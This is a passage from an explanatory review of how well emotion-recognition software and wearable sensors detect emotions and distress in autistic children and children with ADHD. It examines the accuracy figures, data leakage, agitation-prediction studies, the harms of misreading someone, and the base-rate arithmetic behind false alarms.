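Sighthound was the most accurate commercial service overall, labelling 1,566 of 2,602 frames (60.18%) correctly. But 1,393 of the frames were neutral, so labelling every frame "neutral" would have scored 53.5%, less than seven percentage points lower.

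This comparison slightly understates how well the services did. Three of them gave a probability for each emotion, and Kalantarian and colleagues counted a frame as a failure if no emotion scored above 70%, even if the service's best guess was right. That threshold doesn't affect a program that always answers "neutral", but such a program misses every other emotion. If the six labels count equally, regardless of how many frames each has, Amazon, Microsoft and Sighthound score between 37% and 39%, against 17% for the program that always answers "neutral". The services could therefore detect some emotional expressions, mostly smiles.

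A tool meant to notice distress needs to detect anger and sadness more than smiles, but no service recognised more than 6 of the 51 angry frames or 20 of the 60 sad ones. The services also gave different results from one another. The two raters agreed that one child's face was neutral, but Amazon's service labelled it confused, Sighthound's disgusted and Microsoft's happy, while Google's returned no result.

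The test also used only pictures that were clear enough for two raters to agree on. The team reviewed 5,418 frames and discarded 718 because the raters disagreed about the emotion. They discarded another 2,123 because at least one rater thought the frame was unusable, usually because the child had moved or left the shot. (These counts would leave 2,577 frames, 25 fewer than the team analysed.) An app used at home would also have to handle frames like the discarded ones, which made up about half of the total.

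The study had no non-autistic group, so it is unclear from the results how much autism had to do with the errors. The services might have done just as badly on non-autistic seven-year-olds playing charades. The team also did not rule out ADHD, so some of the children may have had both conditions.

The results describe the services as they were in 2020. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its public face-analysis service, and the other companies can change their models at any time, so the 60% is not a reliable measure of a current product's accuracy. The results are still a useful example of how software can score respectably overall while failing almost completely to detect anger.

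### Are autistic faces harder for software?

To find out how well face-reading software works on autistic people, researchers need to run the same software on autistic and non-autistic people in the same situation. Foster and colleagues did this with adults, and the software classified mild expressions as neutral more often in autistic people than in non-autistic people. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments* (Briot, Pizano and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger comparison of 36 autistic and 157 non-autistic children who made facial expressions on request. An algorithm confused anger with joy more often in the autistic children and needed more points on the face to classify their expressions.

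However, *Empathic Behavior and Behavioral Synchrony During Video Conversations* cites a study in which Affectiva's software showed no significant difference in detecting happy faces between autistic children and their non-autistic peers. A small study can miss a real difference, so this does not prove that the software worked equally well for both groups. The finding is consistent with the 2020 results, in which the services detected happiness far better than anything else. Software may perform similarly on the two groups when they smile but differently when they are upset.

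"Autistic faces" may also be too broad a category. Bangerter, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder*, showed three funny home videos to 124 autistic and 41 non-autistic people aged six and over. Software tracked how they raised their lip corners and cheeks, two movements that make up a smile. On average, autistic participants raised their lip corners slightly less than non-autistic participants did, with no clear difference in cheek movement.

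But the autistic participants varied widely. Cluster analysis divided them into 35 people who, on average, smiled more than the non-autistic participants and 89 who smiled less. Those who smiled more were younger, with an average age of 12 compared with 16, and their caregivers described them as more impulsive.

The split into two subgroups calls for some caution. Bangerter and colleagues sorted the autistic participants by how much they smiled, so the subgroups would be expected to differ in smiling. They did not split the non-autistic participants in the same way, and some of those participants may also have smiled a lot or only a little. The finding that two clusters described the autistic group better than one is more informative.

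This variation makes it hard to correct for autism with a single adjustment. If an app counted a weaker smile as happiness whenever the user was autistic, it might become more accurate for the 89 people who smiled less, but it would exaggerate the happiness of the 35 who smiled more than everyone else. Adjusting for each person would make more sense than adjusting for the diagnosis.

The study also doesn't show that the 89 enjoyed the videos less, because the researchers didn't measure what participants felt. Some may have held back because they knew a camera was filming them. Alexithymia, or trouble naming one's feelings, could also be involved. Briot and colleagues describe a study of 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children in which those with more alexithymia showed fewer negative expressions and looked neutral more often. If this holds up in larger groups, people with alexithymia may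 also show the fewest expressions for face-reading software to detect.

In most of this research, when software detects fewer smiles in autistic people, they may be smiling less or the software may be missing their smiles. Ji and colleagues raise this concern about the popular analysis programs, which were trained mainly on adults. Finding out which is true requires people to code the same videos by hand, which is slow and expensive.

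### Retraining on different faces

The obvious remedy is to train the software on the people who will use it. Hallmen and colleagues found that this can take surprisingly little training. They kept each model's backbone, which extracts features from the image, and trained only a new head, which uses those features to classify the emotion, on pictures of children from CAFE. On children who weren't in the training pictures, the new heads were right 75% to 91% of the time, compared with 48% to 66% for the originals. The backbones already captured the relevant details of children's faces, but the original heads drew the boundaries between emotions in the wrong places. Most of the improvement came with pictures of only 10 to 25 children.

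The improvement did not carry over to other pictures. When the team trained a head on three collections of children's faces and tested it on a fourth, the average gain was at most five percentage points, and two of the five models got worse. The new heads had adapted to a particular set of children, way of posing and kind of camera.

Software retrained on "autistic faces" in general may not work any better. A developer would probably need labelled pictures from the school or home where the software will run, and those labels would have the same weaknesses as any others.

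Ji and colleagues have done the most substantial work on autistic children. They filmed 66 autistic and 32 non-autistic children aged 2 to 12 in China, posing and reacting spontaneously. Trained coders marked which facial muscles were moving in about 130,000 frames. The team trained six models on this material and released them for other researchers.

The best model was right about 94% of the time on average. But most facial movements are absent from most frames, so a model can score very highly by always predicting no movement. The team therefore also calculated the F1 score, which is high only if a model detects most of the real movements and raises few false alarms. It runs from 0 to 100, and the best model averaged 52. The model scored 84 for detecting raised lip corners, as in a smile, but only 3 for lowered lip corners, as in a sad mouth, even though its accuracy on that movement was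 99.4%. Very few frames showed lowered lip corners, so the model had little to learn from, and missing them barely reduced its accuracy.

The scores cover autistic and non-autistic children together, so they don't show whether the training helped autistic children in particular. The autistic children also used a wider variety of muscle combinations for the same emotion, so a model needs more examples to cover them. Even if a program detected facial movements perfectly, someone would still have to decide what they mean. Still, a parent can check a report of "lips pressed together", unlike a report of "angry".

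### Using emotion software to identify autism

*Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos* (Rasool and Washington, 2026) used emotion recognition to predict whether children were autistic, not to test how well the software read their emotions. The study used 100 videos from the same charades game, half of them of autistic children. Software estimated the emotion in each frame, and a second program used this information to make the prediction. When the emotion software was not confident enough or gave no answer, the researchers replaced its output with annotations by carefully vetted human workers.

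At the strictest setting, which required 90% confidence, people took over 597 of 1,000 frames. The combined system reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.54 for the software alone. AUROC is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen autistic child higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic child, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

Neither figure measures how accurately the software recognised emotions. It may have been right about many of the 597 frames without being 90% sure. It could also have labelled every face correctly and still failed to identify autism if both groups of children were acting out the same emotions. The study does suggest that the human annotations contained useful information that the software's output lacked. Rasool and Washington call their findings exploratory and say they cannot isolate the effect of substituting human annotations.

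Identifying autism from facial expressions and identifying emotions from them may be conflicting goals. A program that identifies autism depends on differences between the expressions of autistic and non-autistic children, but a program that identifies emotions has to work despite those differences. Good results at one task are not a reason to buy a program for the other.

### General-purpose AI models

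The models behind current chatbots can analyse pictures and video without special training in emotion recognition. They can also use the setting, which could help when the face alone is misleading, as in the close-up of Serena Williams.

The early evidence comes from computer-generated faces. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) tested models on 2,500 portraits, each of which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. The models scored below the level of expert agreement when the researcher took their ratings from their written answers, but above it with a better extraction method. Older tests may therefore have underrated such models. However, the study measured only how well the models matched experts' opinions of how a face looks, and none of the portraits showed an autistic person expressing an emotion they had felt.

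Researchers applying these models to autistic children have mostly tried to identify autism. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained and tested a model on video, audio and dialogue from 1,035 participants at 27 sites in China (*A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, 2026). Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues adapted a model to score autism-related behaviour in short home videos (*Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, 2026). *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* (2025) is also about predicting autism from home videos.

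No published study seems to have tested whether a general-purpose model can identify what an autistic person or a person with ADHD is feeling. These models are much more capable than the services from 2020, so the failures of those services are weak evidence of how well these models would perform. But a developer who puts one in an app for autistic children has no accuracy figure to give parents.

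### Facial analysis in ADHD

No published study seems to have tested how accurately software identifies emotions in people with diagnosed ADHD, either. Karabekiroglu and colleagues used software to measure how children with ADHD moved their faces, but did not test how accurately it identified their emotions. The study closest to such a test is *Neurobiosensory and Visual Patterns of Attentional and Emotional Functioning in Children* (Azevedo, Sousa and colleagues, 2026), which looked at schoolchildren in Portugal.

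The children did attention tests and then looked at a screen while an eye tracker followed their gaze and a webcam recorded their faces. Software estimated their emotions from the video. A classifier combined these measures to separate 130 children with poorer attention from 130 with better attention. When tested on a fifth of the children, it classified 94.2% correctly, with an AUROC of 0.95. It identified 88.5% of those with poorer attention, which works out at 23 of 26, and wrongly flagged none of the others.

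In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 549 children, Azevedo and colleagues presented the work as early screening for ADHD. The published version covers 260 children and refers to "attentional performance" instead. The new wording is better because the researchers grouped the children by how they did on attention tests, and a child can do badly on those for many reasons, such as anxiety or a bad night's sleep. The high accuracy may also be partly circular, since attention tests were among the measures the researchers combined.

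The 94% therefore does not show that the software identified the children's emotions correctly. The software appears to belong to the same family as one of the five models that Hallmen and colleagues tested. That model did only slightly better on spontaneous video of children than always answering "happy". In one of the Portuguese tasks, the children had to name coloured shapes aloud as fast as they could, so their mouths kept opening. When the five models wrongly detected surprise, the most common cause was an open mouth. Azevedo and colleagues report that children with poorer attention showed more "emotional reactivity", but some of that reactivity may have been talking or moving.

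The study also kept only children with complete data and stable eye tracking. This makes the measurements cleaner, but it could have excluded the most restless children. In the charades study, 39% of the frames were judged unusable by at least one rater, mostly because of movement or because the child had left the shot. A camera may capture even fewer usable frames of a child with ADHD who doesn't sit still.

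## Detecting distress with wearable sensors

A wearable sensor keeps recording when a child turns away from a camera or leaves the room. It can also detect changes that nobody can see, such as a faster pulse. Several research teams have therefore used wearables to look for agitation, the rising distress that can precede aggression or self-injury. Their models usually do better than chance, but the margin depends heavily on how the teams tested them.

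### What the sensors measure

Most wearables used to detect distress measure heart rate. According to Olinic and colleagues, a chest strap gives precise readings because, unlike a watch, it detects the heart's electrical signals directly. Both can also measure heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between beats changes. One gap might last 0.80 seconds and the next 0.86. The gaps usually become more even when someone is stressed, but this also happens during exercise.

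Skin conductance rises when people sweat, and electrodes on the wrist or ankle can detect changes in sweating that are too small to see. Short peaks in conductance appear one to several seconds after their cause. Skin temperature changes more slowly, as small blood vessels narrow or widen.

Motion sensors can detect hitting, running or rocking, but they can't show why a child is moving. A microphone records the pitch and loudness of vocal sounds, including grunts and cries, so it can be useful with children who don't speak.

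Heart rate and skin conductance measure arousal, which fear, excitement and exercise can all raise. A child may have a heart rate of 125 beats per minute because they are frightened of a dog, thrilled to see it or chasing it. A motion sensor could detect the running, but it would not distinguish fright from delight.

*Rethinking AI-Driven Speech and Sensory Regulation*, a review in a student journal, proposes suppressing alerts during vigorous movement. This would prevent many false alarms at playtime, but it could also suppress the alert for a child who is hitting himself.

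More arousal can even accompany a better mood. *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents* describes a study of 60 autistic children in which those with more frequent peaks in skin conductance tended to have less negative mood and less trouble regulating their emotions. Larger peaks, however, were associated with less adaptive behaviour. Results for heart rate also conflict. Of the studies Romani and colleagues reviewed, one found that heart rate predicted challenging behaviour in 13 preschoolers, while two others, with three and four children, found no consistent link.

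### Provoking mild agitation

Researchers at Vanderbilt University tried to detect agitation before it led to anything dangerous. Their study, *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026), included 15 autistic children and teenagers aged 3 to 17, who each took part in two sessions.

Agitation might not occur naturally during a short visit, so clinicians provoked it. They first asked caregivers what usually upset each child and how the child showed it. A session began with several minutes of free play with the child's favourite things. The clinician then did something the child disliked, such as taking a toy away or asking for an unwelcome task. At the first clear sign of agitation, the clinician stopped, let the child go back to playing, and after a while started again.

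Caregivers gave informed consent, and the young people gave assent if they could. The caregiver watched from the next room with a session manager, who confirmed the signs of agitation. The team told participants and caregivers that they could pause or stop at any time, and none chose to stop. The team paid $40 after the first visit and $90 after the second, and reported no adverse events.

The stopping rule partly protects children who can't say they want to stop, because their distress ends the provocation, but it is a weak substitute for asking them. A three-year-old who doesn't end a session may not have understood that he could. Annotators later marked 2,263 signs of agitation, or about 75 per session. One provocation may have produced several signs, but some children evidently became upset many times.

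The participants wore a shirt with five motion sensors, and a microphone was attached to their clothing. The team also offered a wrist or ankle device to measure pulse and skin conductance, but only seven of the 15 participants provided data from it, because some chose not to wear it. The team did not make them wear it, unlike the researchers who placed a sensor out of a child's reach.

Trained annotators watched the videos and marked when each sign of agitation began. Clinicians and caregivers had identified the signs for each child, so the labels drew on knowledge that a stranger would lack. Two people separately annotated a fifth of the recordings, and their agreement was high, with kappa consistently above 0.85.

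### What the Vanderbilt model detected

Fifteen children provide too little data to train a large neural network from scratch. The team therefore used four encoders, networks that other researchers had already trained on large collections of sound, movement, pulse and skin-conductance recordings. Each encoder turns 15 seconds of data into a list of numbers, the same role that backbones have in face-reading software. A shared network combines the lists, and a separate small final layer for each child turns the result into an agitation score.

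At the onset marked by the annotators, the model's average AUROC was 0.724 (0.5 is chance). A version without the earlier training scored 0.583. The model did better than chance for 13 of the 15 participants. It did worse than chance for a child who grunted loudly, cried, kicked and threw things, so obvious signs of distress did not guarantee accurate detection.

Most of the useful information came from the microphone. On average, removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.126, while removing any other signal changed it by less than 0.02. The effect of removing the microphone varied widely between children, with a drop of 0.036 for one child and 0.351 for another. For the seven participants with data from the wrist or ankle device, that device alone reached an AUROC of 0.560, compared with 0.699 for all the sensors together, which suggests that an ordinary smartwatch may not be enough.

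The voice result also needs some caution. The microphone was in a room with a clinician who regularly made unwelcome demands, and agitation tended to follow those demands. The model may therefore have learned partly from the clinician's voice, and the team reports no test for this. The model would not have that clue in a classroom where nobody is following a script.

The AUROC fell to 0.632 when the model used data from 15 seconds before the marked onset and to 0.608 at 30 seconds. The team notes that no clinician had judged whether the child was already agitated during these earlier periods. Recordings made close together also resemble each other, so it is hard to tell whether the model detected agitation early or only picked up this similarity.

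One 11-year-old boy had 366 signs in two sessions. Even if each session had lasted two hours, that would be an average of one sign every 39 seconds. Data from 30 seconds before one sign could therefore include the previous one, so the model may sometimes have detected agitation that was already visible.

### When the test data are too familiar

The Vanderbilt team also got an AUROC of 0.994 from the same model and recordings when it chose and divided the data differently. In the main test, the team split each child's recordings into five consecutive blocks, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. For the comparison, it balanced the numbers of agitated and calm stretches and assigned them to training or testing at random. A test stretch could then closely resemble a training stretch from a few seconds earlier, so the model could do well by recognising the moment rather than the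 agitation.

This is an example of data leakage, in which information about the test gets into the training. It can also happen when recordings of the same person are used for both. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give the example of a program that tries to identify Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the researchers mix up ten recordings of each person and divide them between training and testing, the program can learn that anyone who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy. It will get every test recording right, but only by recognising the four people. On new people, it will be right only about half the time.

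Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to make clinical predictions, and found that 28 had put records from the same person in both the training and test data. The median error was 5.60% in studies that mixed records this way and 13.00% in those that kept people separate. The studies tackled different problems, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. The team also tried both methods on one set of recordings of people walking, sitting and doing other everyday activities. With data from two people, the error was 2% when records were mixed and 27% when people were kept separate. With data from 30 people, the error was still about 2% when records were mixed, but fell to about 7% when people were kept separate.

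If a company plans to adjust its software to each customer, it can fairly train on a person's earlier recordings and test on their later ones. The Vanderbilt test roughly fits this kind of product, although some of the training data was recorded after the test block, and often in the same session. The test doesn't show how well the model would work for a new child. Because the model has a separate final layer for each child, a new child would first need labelled recordings, which might mean deliberately provoking them in more sessions.

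*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, M. A. Little's reply to Saeb and colleagues, argues that an important problem remains even when a model is tested on different people from those it was trained on. A model can also pass a test on new people from one school and fail elsewhere because the sensors are different.

### Forecasts in four hospitals

The largest study of this kind took place in psychiatric hospitals. Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths*, enrolled 86 autistic patients with their guardians' consent. Eight could not wear the wristband, often because they disliked how it felt, and eight others left before anyone could observe them. The remaining 70 were aged 5 to 19, and nearly half spoke very little.

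Staff observed participants for 497 hours of lessons, meals, therapy and free time, and recorded 6,665 episodes of self-injury, tantrums or meltdowns, and aggression towards others. A wristband measured each participant's pulse, skin conductance and movement. Every 15 seconds, a model estimated whether an episode would occur soon.

The model predicted whether aggressive behaviour would begin at any time in the next three minutes, with an AUROC of 0.80. Although this headline result is described as "3 minutes before" the behaviour, a correct prediction might come only seconds ahead.

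The AUROC of 0.80 also comes from training on the first 80% of each session and testing on the rest, so every patient was in both sets. The same type of model had an AUROC of 0.77 on new patients. This fairly small drop suggests that the model did not succeed mainly by recognising individual patients.

A bigger concern is that the model used the time since the last episode, which came from staff observations. Episodes often cluster, and one patient had 1,318 episodes of self-injury. A nurse who has just seen an episode already knows that another may follow. When Imbiriba and colleagues measured the time from the end of the last episode and excluded moments when an episode was already under way, the AUROC for new patients fell to 0.73.

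Romani and colleagues highlight a much larger drop, from 0.82 with the staff's observations to 0.56 without them, which is barely above chance. The 0.82 comes from a different type of model than the headline result. Imbiriba and colleagues report that, without the observations, their headline model often did better than this other type, so 0.56 may be too low for the best available model. Even so, there is little reason to think that the wristband alone could achieve 0.80.

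### Forecasts in a classroom

*Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting* covers nine male students aged 10 to 21 at a residential centre in New York State. They wore a sensor, usually on the ankle, that measured movement, skin conductance and skin temperature. The team collected 110.7 hours of data during ordinary classes, with consent from parents or guardians, and tested its model on students left out of the training data.

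The model predicted behaviour ten minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.78, but most of that behaviour was repetitive movement. Clinicians call such movement stereotypy, and much of it may be stimming. The recordings contained more than 1,200 episodes of repetitive movement, about 700 of self-injury and 100 of aggression. When the researchers used a model to distinguish the three behaviours, it identified 2% of the aggression and 1% of the self-injury. A teacher using the system to prevent injuries would mainly receive alerts about rocking and jumping.

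The AUROC also fell surprisingly little as the model predicted further ahead. It was 0.79 for current behaviour, 0.78 for behaviour ten minutes later and still above 0.75 at 30 minutes. The model may have been detecting long restless spells, since a student who is rocking now may well be rocking in ten minutes. Movement accounted for about 90% of the model's decisions, which fits this explanation.

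At the threshold the team used, about two in three alerts would be false alarms, and the model would miss 45% of the moments it was supposed to predict. It also failed on an outside dataset recorded with a different sensor on the wrist, so a school could not simply load the model onto another wristband. The device, its position and the rate of measurement had all changed at once, so this failure doesn't show that the approach can't work elsewhere.

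### Why the three results cannot be ranked

| Study | Participants | What the model detected | Timing | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | 15 young people in therapy centres | Each child's own signs of mild agitation | At the marked onset | Same people, another stretch of time | 0.724 |
| Vanderbilt | Same | Same | 30 seconds earlier | Same | 0.608 |
| Imbiriba and colleagues | 70 hospital patients | Self-injury, meltdowns and aggression | Any time in the next three minutes | Same people, later in the session | 0.80 |
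| Imbiriba and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | New people | 0.77 |
| *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors* | 9 students in class | Repetitive movement, self-injury and aggression | Ten minutes later | New people | 0.78 |

The classroom system has a higher AUROC in the table than Vanderbilt's and predicts much further ahead, but it may have had an easier task. Subtle agitation is probably harder to detect than vigorous rocking, and the Vanderbilt team was trying to detect distress before a serious episode, while the other two teams were predicting the episodes themselves.

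AUROC also depends on which moments the target is compared with. A screaming child is easier to tell from one who is quietly drawing than from one who is running around at playtime. The Vanderbilt team took its calm examples from moments at least 15 seconds away from any marked sign, whereas the other studies used ordinary days in a hospital or school. To find out which model is best, researchers would have to run all three on the same people, with the same labels and the same data split.

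### Doubts about advance prediction

In a review published in March 2026, before the Vanderbilt and classroom studies, Romani and colleagues questioned whether anyone had reliably predicted severe behaviour more than 30 seconds ahead. Eleven of the 13 studies they reviewed reported a link between body signals and later behaviour, but only five built predictive models, and three of those used data from the same 20 patients.

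In the first analysis of those 20 patients, a model of the whole group reached an AUROC of 0.71, and models of individuals reached 0.84. Romani and colleagues object that the group model was trained and tested on data from the same patients. A later analysis of the same data reached 0.98, which they attribute to even more overfitting, meaning that the model had learned quirks of its data that would not recur. In another study, of seven children, a group model was 82% accurate on children who were not in its training data. The reviewers suspect that the researchers chose which measurements to use after looking at all the data, including the test data.

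The evidence for a 30-second warning is weak, but these criticisms don't show that prediction is impossible. Romani and colleagues recommend keeping both people and time periods separate between training and testing, then trying the systems in everyday use. The classroom study kept people separate, and the Vanderbilt study kept time periods separate. None of the three studies tested live alerts, so they cannot show whether a warning would have prevented anything.

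### The case for an early warning

The argument for continuing this research doesn't depend on near-perfect accuracy. Caregivers often know a child's signs well, but they can't watch continuously while cooking or teaching, and they can't see changes in skin conductance. If an alert only prompts a teacher to lower the noise or offer a break, a false alarm does little harm, while a missed case can end in injury. How many false alarms people will tolerate depends on how rare the episodes are. An alert becomes much more dangerous if staff respond with restraint or coercion, which Romani and colleagues warn could happen.

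A record of when agitation rises could also help identify its causes. Behaviour specialists now have to reconstruct events from memory and written observations. If a boy's agitation rises every day before lunch, the school might find that the dining hall is too loud, and making it quieter could help him more than an alert.

The Vanderbilt team says its eventual goal is a device that alerts the wearer, who could then take a break or use a strategy they had chosen beforehand. But the current system needs a microphone and a shirt fitted with sensors, and the team says it isn't ready for use outside the clinic. A microphone that runs all day would also record classmates and relatives.

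*QU team develops AI device to detect distress in autistic kids* (Varghese, 2026) describes SafeSignals, a system from a Qatar University team led by the engineer John-John Cabibihan. Wearable sensors track heart rate, sweating and movement, while other sensors monitor the surroundings for possible triggers. The system alerts parents, teachers or other caregivers when a child's stress appears to rise. Cabibihan says that in pilot sessions, a robot gently re-engaged children to help them calm down. The team has a patent and is seeking companies to license or develop the system.

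Monitoring the surroundings is a sensible addition, because a sudden loud noise could help explain a faster pulse. However, Varghese reports that SafeSignals "accurately identifies stress" without giving an accuracy figure or the number of children in the pilot. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* describes an earlier study in which Alban, a member of the SafeSignals team, and colleagues reported 99% accuracy with wristbands on five autistic children. Before relying on that figure, a buyer should ask how the researchers divided their data into training and test sets, since the Vanderbilt model was 97% accurate when its test windows came from a random split.

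### What researchers have tested in ADHD

The most direct test of whether alerts help is a trial by Romanowicz, Saliba and colleagues (2025), *Feasibility of Digital Augmentation of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy*. The researchers recruited 50 children aged 3 to 7 with serious behaviour problems. ADHD was the most common diagnosis, with 27 children, and five children were autistic. Parents consented and the children assented. All the families were offered a 12-session therapy that teaches parents to give positive attention and use safe discipline. The researchers randomly assigned 28 children to a group whose parents also received alerts from the child's smartwatch.

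The watch triggered an alert when a child's heart rate averaged 105 to 129 beats per minute over ten minutes. A message on the parent's phone then reminded them to pay attention to the child and use the skills from therapy. Parents typically opened the alert within four seconds. Tantrums lasted an average of 10.4 minutes in the group with alerts and 22.1 minutes in the group without, according to parents' reports. Scores for the children's overall behaviour did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

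The shorter tantrums are encouraging, but the reason is uncertain. Parents timed the tantrums themselves, and the group with alerts logged 573, against 359 in the smaller comparison group. The alerts may have led parents to log brief tantrums they would otherwise have ignored, which would lower the average length. The alerts may also have helped simply by reminding parents to use their skills. A comparison group that received the same alerts at random times would show whether the heart-rate trigger mattered.

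A young child can easily reach 105 beats per minute while playing, and stimulants, which half of the children took, can also raise heart rate. The trigger came from an earlier study, *Machine Learning Identifies Smartwatch-Based Physiological Biomarker for Predicting Disruptive Behavior in Children*. Romani and colleagues report that this study involved ten psychiatric inpatients aged 7 to 10. Most of the children in the trial were younger, and all lived at home. Romanowicz and colleagues don't say how many alerts came without a tantrum, and they don't give separate results for the children with ADHD. Parents logged 43% of the tantrums in the alert group independently of any alert.

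In *Machine Learning-Based Aggression Detection in Children with ADHD*, Park, Dehghan Rouzi and colleagues (2023) used a motion sensor worn on the waist to detect physical aggression in 39 children, 35 of whom had ADHD. Parents logged aggressive incidents, and the model distinguished aggressive minutes from others with an AUROC of 0.893. It was designed to detect aggression as it happened, not to predict it or infer an emotion.

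That result has the same weakness as the walking-speed example. Park and colleagues randomly divided individual minutes between training and testing, so minutes from the same child, and even the same incident, could be in both sets. The child's age was the most useful input, followed by movement and a parent questionnaire about the child's behaviour. Because age and questionnaire scores don't change from one minute to the next, they can help a model identify which children are more often aggressive, but not when one of them is about to hit someone.

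A feasibility study in special-education classrooms, *Ecological Momentary Assessment of emotional dysregulation and outbursts among youth with ADHD*, found that young children with ADHD generally tolerated a sensor watch well. The watch sometimes recorded a rise in skin conductance when observers had noted no unusual behaviour. The researchers suggest that the watch may have detected emotion that observers could not see. A warm room or an exciting story could also explain the rise, and there is no way to tell the cause without the children's own accounts.

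A threshold developed for autistic children would probably need changing for children with ADHD. *Physiological parameters to support attention deficit hyperactivity disorder diagnosis in children* cites several studies in which people with ADHD had lower skin conductance at rest than other people. In one study, children with ADHD had higher skin conductance than others while making decisions, so even a threshold designed for ADHD might work in one lesson and fail in the next.

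## What wrong readings cost and when a system should act

Every emotion-recognition system that researchers have tested makes mistakes, so whoever sets one up has to decide how likely distress must be before the system acts. The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with missed distress.

No published study seems to have documented harm to autistic people or people with ADHD from software misreading their emotions. The evidence of harm comes from cases where doctors, nurses, therapists and others made similar mistakes without software.

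### Mistakes and their consequences

The most serious documented harm comes from missing distress because someone looks calm. For *Communication barriers in perinatal care for autistic women*, Brilhante, Brasil and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 autistic women in Brazil. One arrived at an emergency department in a lot of pain, but the triage nurse told her she didn't look it and gave her a green wristband, which meant she could wait. When the baby came, she froze, could not call out, and gave birth in the reception area. She said her "poker face is the same for everything". These are the women's own recollections, some years old, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that poor communication caused the medical outcomes.

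Camera-based software could easily make the nurse's mistake. In Foster and colleagues' study, commercial software labelled autistic adults' mild expressions neutral more often than other people's. A heart-rate sensor might do better. In *Pain Reactivity and Plasma β-Endorphin in Children and Adolescents with Autistic Disorder*, 41.3% of the autistic participants showed no visible reaction to a blood test, although the group's heart rate rose markedly. The researchers warn against concluding that someone who shows no pain feels none.

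*Physiological and communicative emotional disconcordance in children on the autism spectrum* describes a milder test. Researchers gave 41 autistic and 39 non-autistic children a transparent container of toys that they couldn't open, and measured their heart rates. On average, the two groups had similar heart rates and showed similar amounts of distress. Heart rate was linked to visible or audible signs of stress in the non-autistic children but not in the autistic children. The researchers conclude that adults may miss autistic children's stress, so they favour wearable sensors. By their own estimate they needed 50 children in each group, so a weak link in the autistic children may have gone undetected.

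If someone mistakes stimming for distress, they may interrupt a person who was fine. *'People should be allowed to do what they like'* cites a survey of 100 autistic adults in which 80% generally or sometimes enjoyed stimming and 69% used it to calm down, yet 72% had been told not to do it. In *'If I don't Do It, I'm Out of Rhythm'*, autistic adults looked back on childhood therapies that had interrupted harmless movements such as hand flapping and pacing. The therapies reduced these movements, which had helped the participants cope with overwhelming surroundings. One participant contrasted these with therapies for harmful behaviour, such as hitting oneself, and said those might work in a crisis.

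The harm these adults describe came from people, but software could plausibly add to it. For example, teachers who acted on every alert from the classroom system would often interrupt a student who was rocking or jumping.

Telling software to ignore stimming wouldn't be safe, though. In *Describing the communication of autistic people during experiences of distress*, Oldenburg, Gibbons and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that some people flapped their hands or rocked when distressed, while others withdrew or went quiet. They warn that when people misunderstand these signs, help can come late or be the wrong kind.

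Software can also mistake pleasant excitement for distress, because both raise the heart rate. The harm from this error is predicted rather than observed. For example, a father might call his daughter away from a party game because her watch registered her excitement as distress. If this happened often, she might stop wanting to wear it.

A neutral face may also look like disinterest. The closest evidence is *How healthcare systems are experienced by autistic adults in the United Kingdom*, a review in which autistic adults reported that staff mistook their communication difficulties for rudeness or reluctance to engage in treatment. In more severe cases, staff took a lack of eye contact for a sign of psychosis. The review shows that misjudging someone's manner can affect their care, but not what happens when software mistakes a neutral face for boredom.

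In *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (2021), Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues listed commercial products that assessed students' engagement and job candidates' faces. They expected such systems to evaluate "neuroatypical" people less fairly because the training data include too few of them. A student could get a poor report, or a candidate could be turned down for a job, without learning why.

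For people with ADHD, all of these harms are expected but have not been documented. A system might give a low engagement score to a pupil who looks out of the window while listening, or label a pupil who fidgets "agitated".

A person checking each reading would catch some of these mistakes, and Hernandez and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes uses. But they also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. For example, a teacher who thinks a boy looks happy may doubt their own judgement when a screen shows "distress likely".

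### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a detector has 70% sensitivity, which means that it gives an alert in 70% of the moments when a child is agitated. It also has 70% specificity, so it gives no alert in 70% of the moments when the child is not agitated. The child is agitated in 5% of all moments, which is the base rate. In 1,000 moments, the detector would produce these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
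|---|---|---|---|
| Agitated | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Not agitated | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 alerts are right, or about 11%. The child is calm so much of the time that even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more alerts than the agitation does. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

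The detector still provides some information. An alert raises the probability of agitation from 5% to 11%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 2%. But if each moment is a minute, a six-hour school day would produce about 115 alerts, about 103 of them false. Even if the software merged alerts from neighbouring minutes, the teacher would probably stop paying attention to them.

The same detector would be much more useful for a child who is agitated 30% of the time, because half of its alerts would be right. For a child who is agitated 5% of the time, it would need a specificity above 96%, at the same sensitivity, for half of its alerts to be right.

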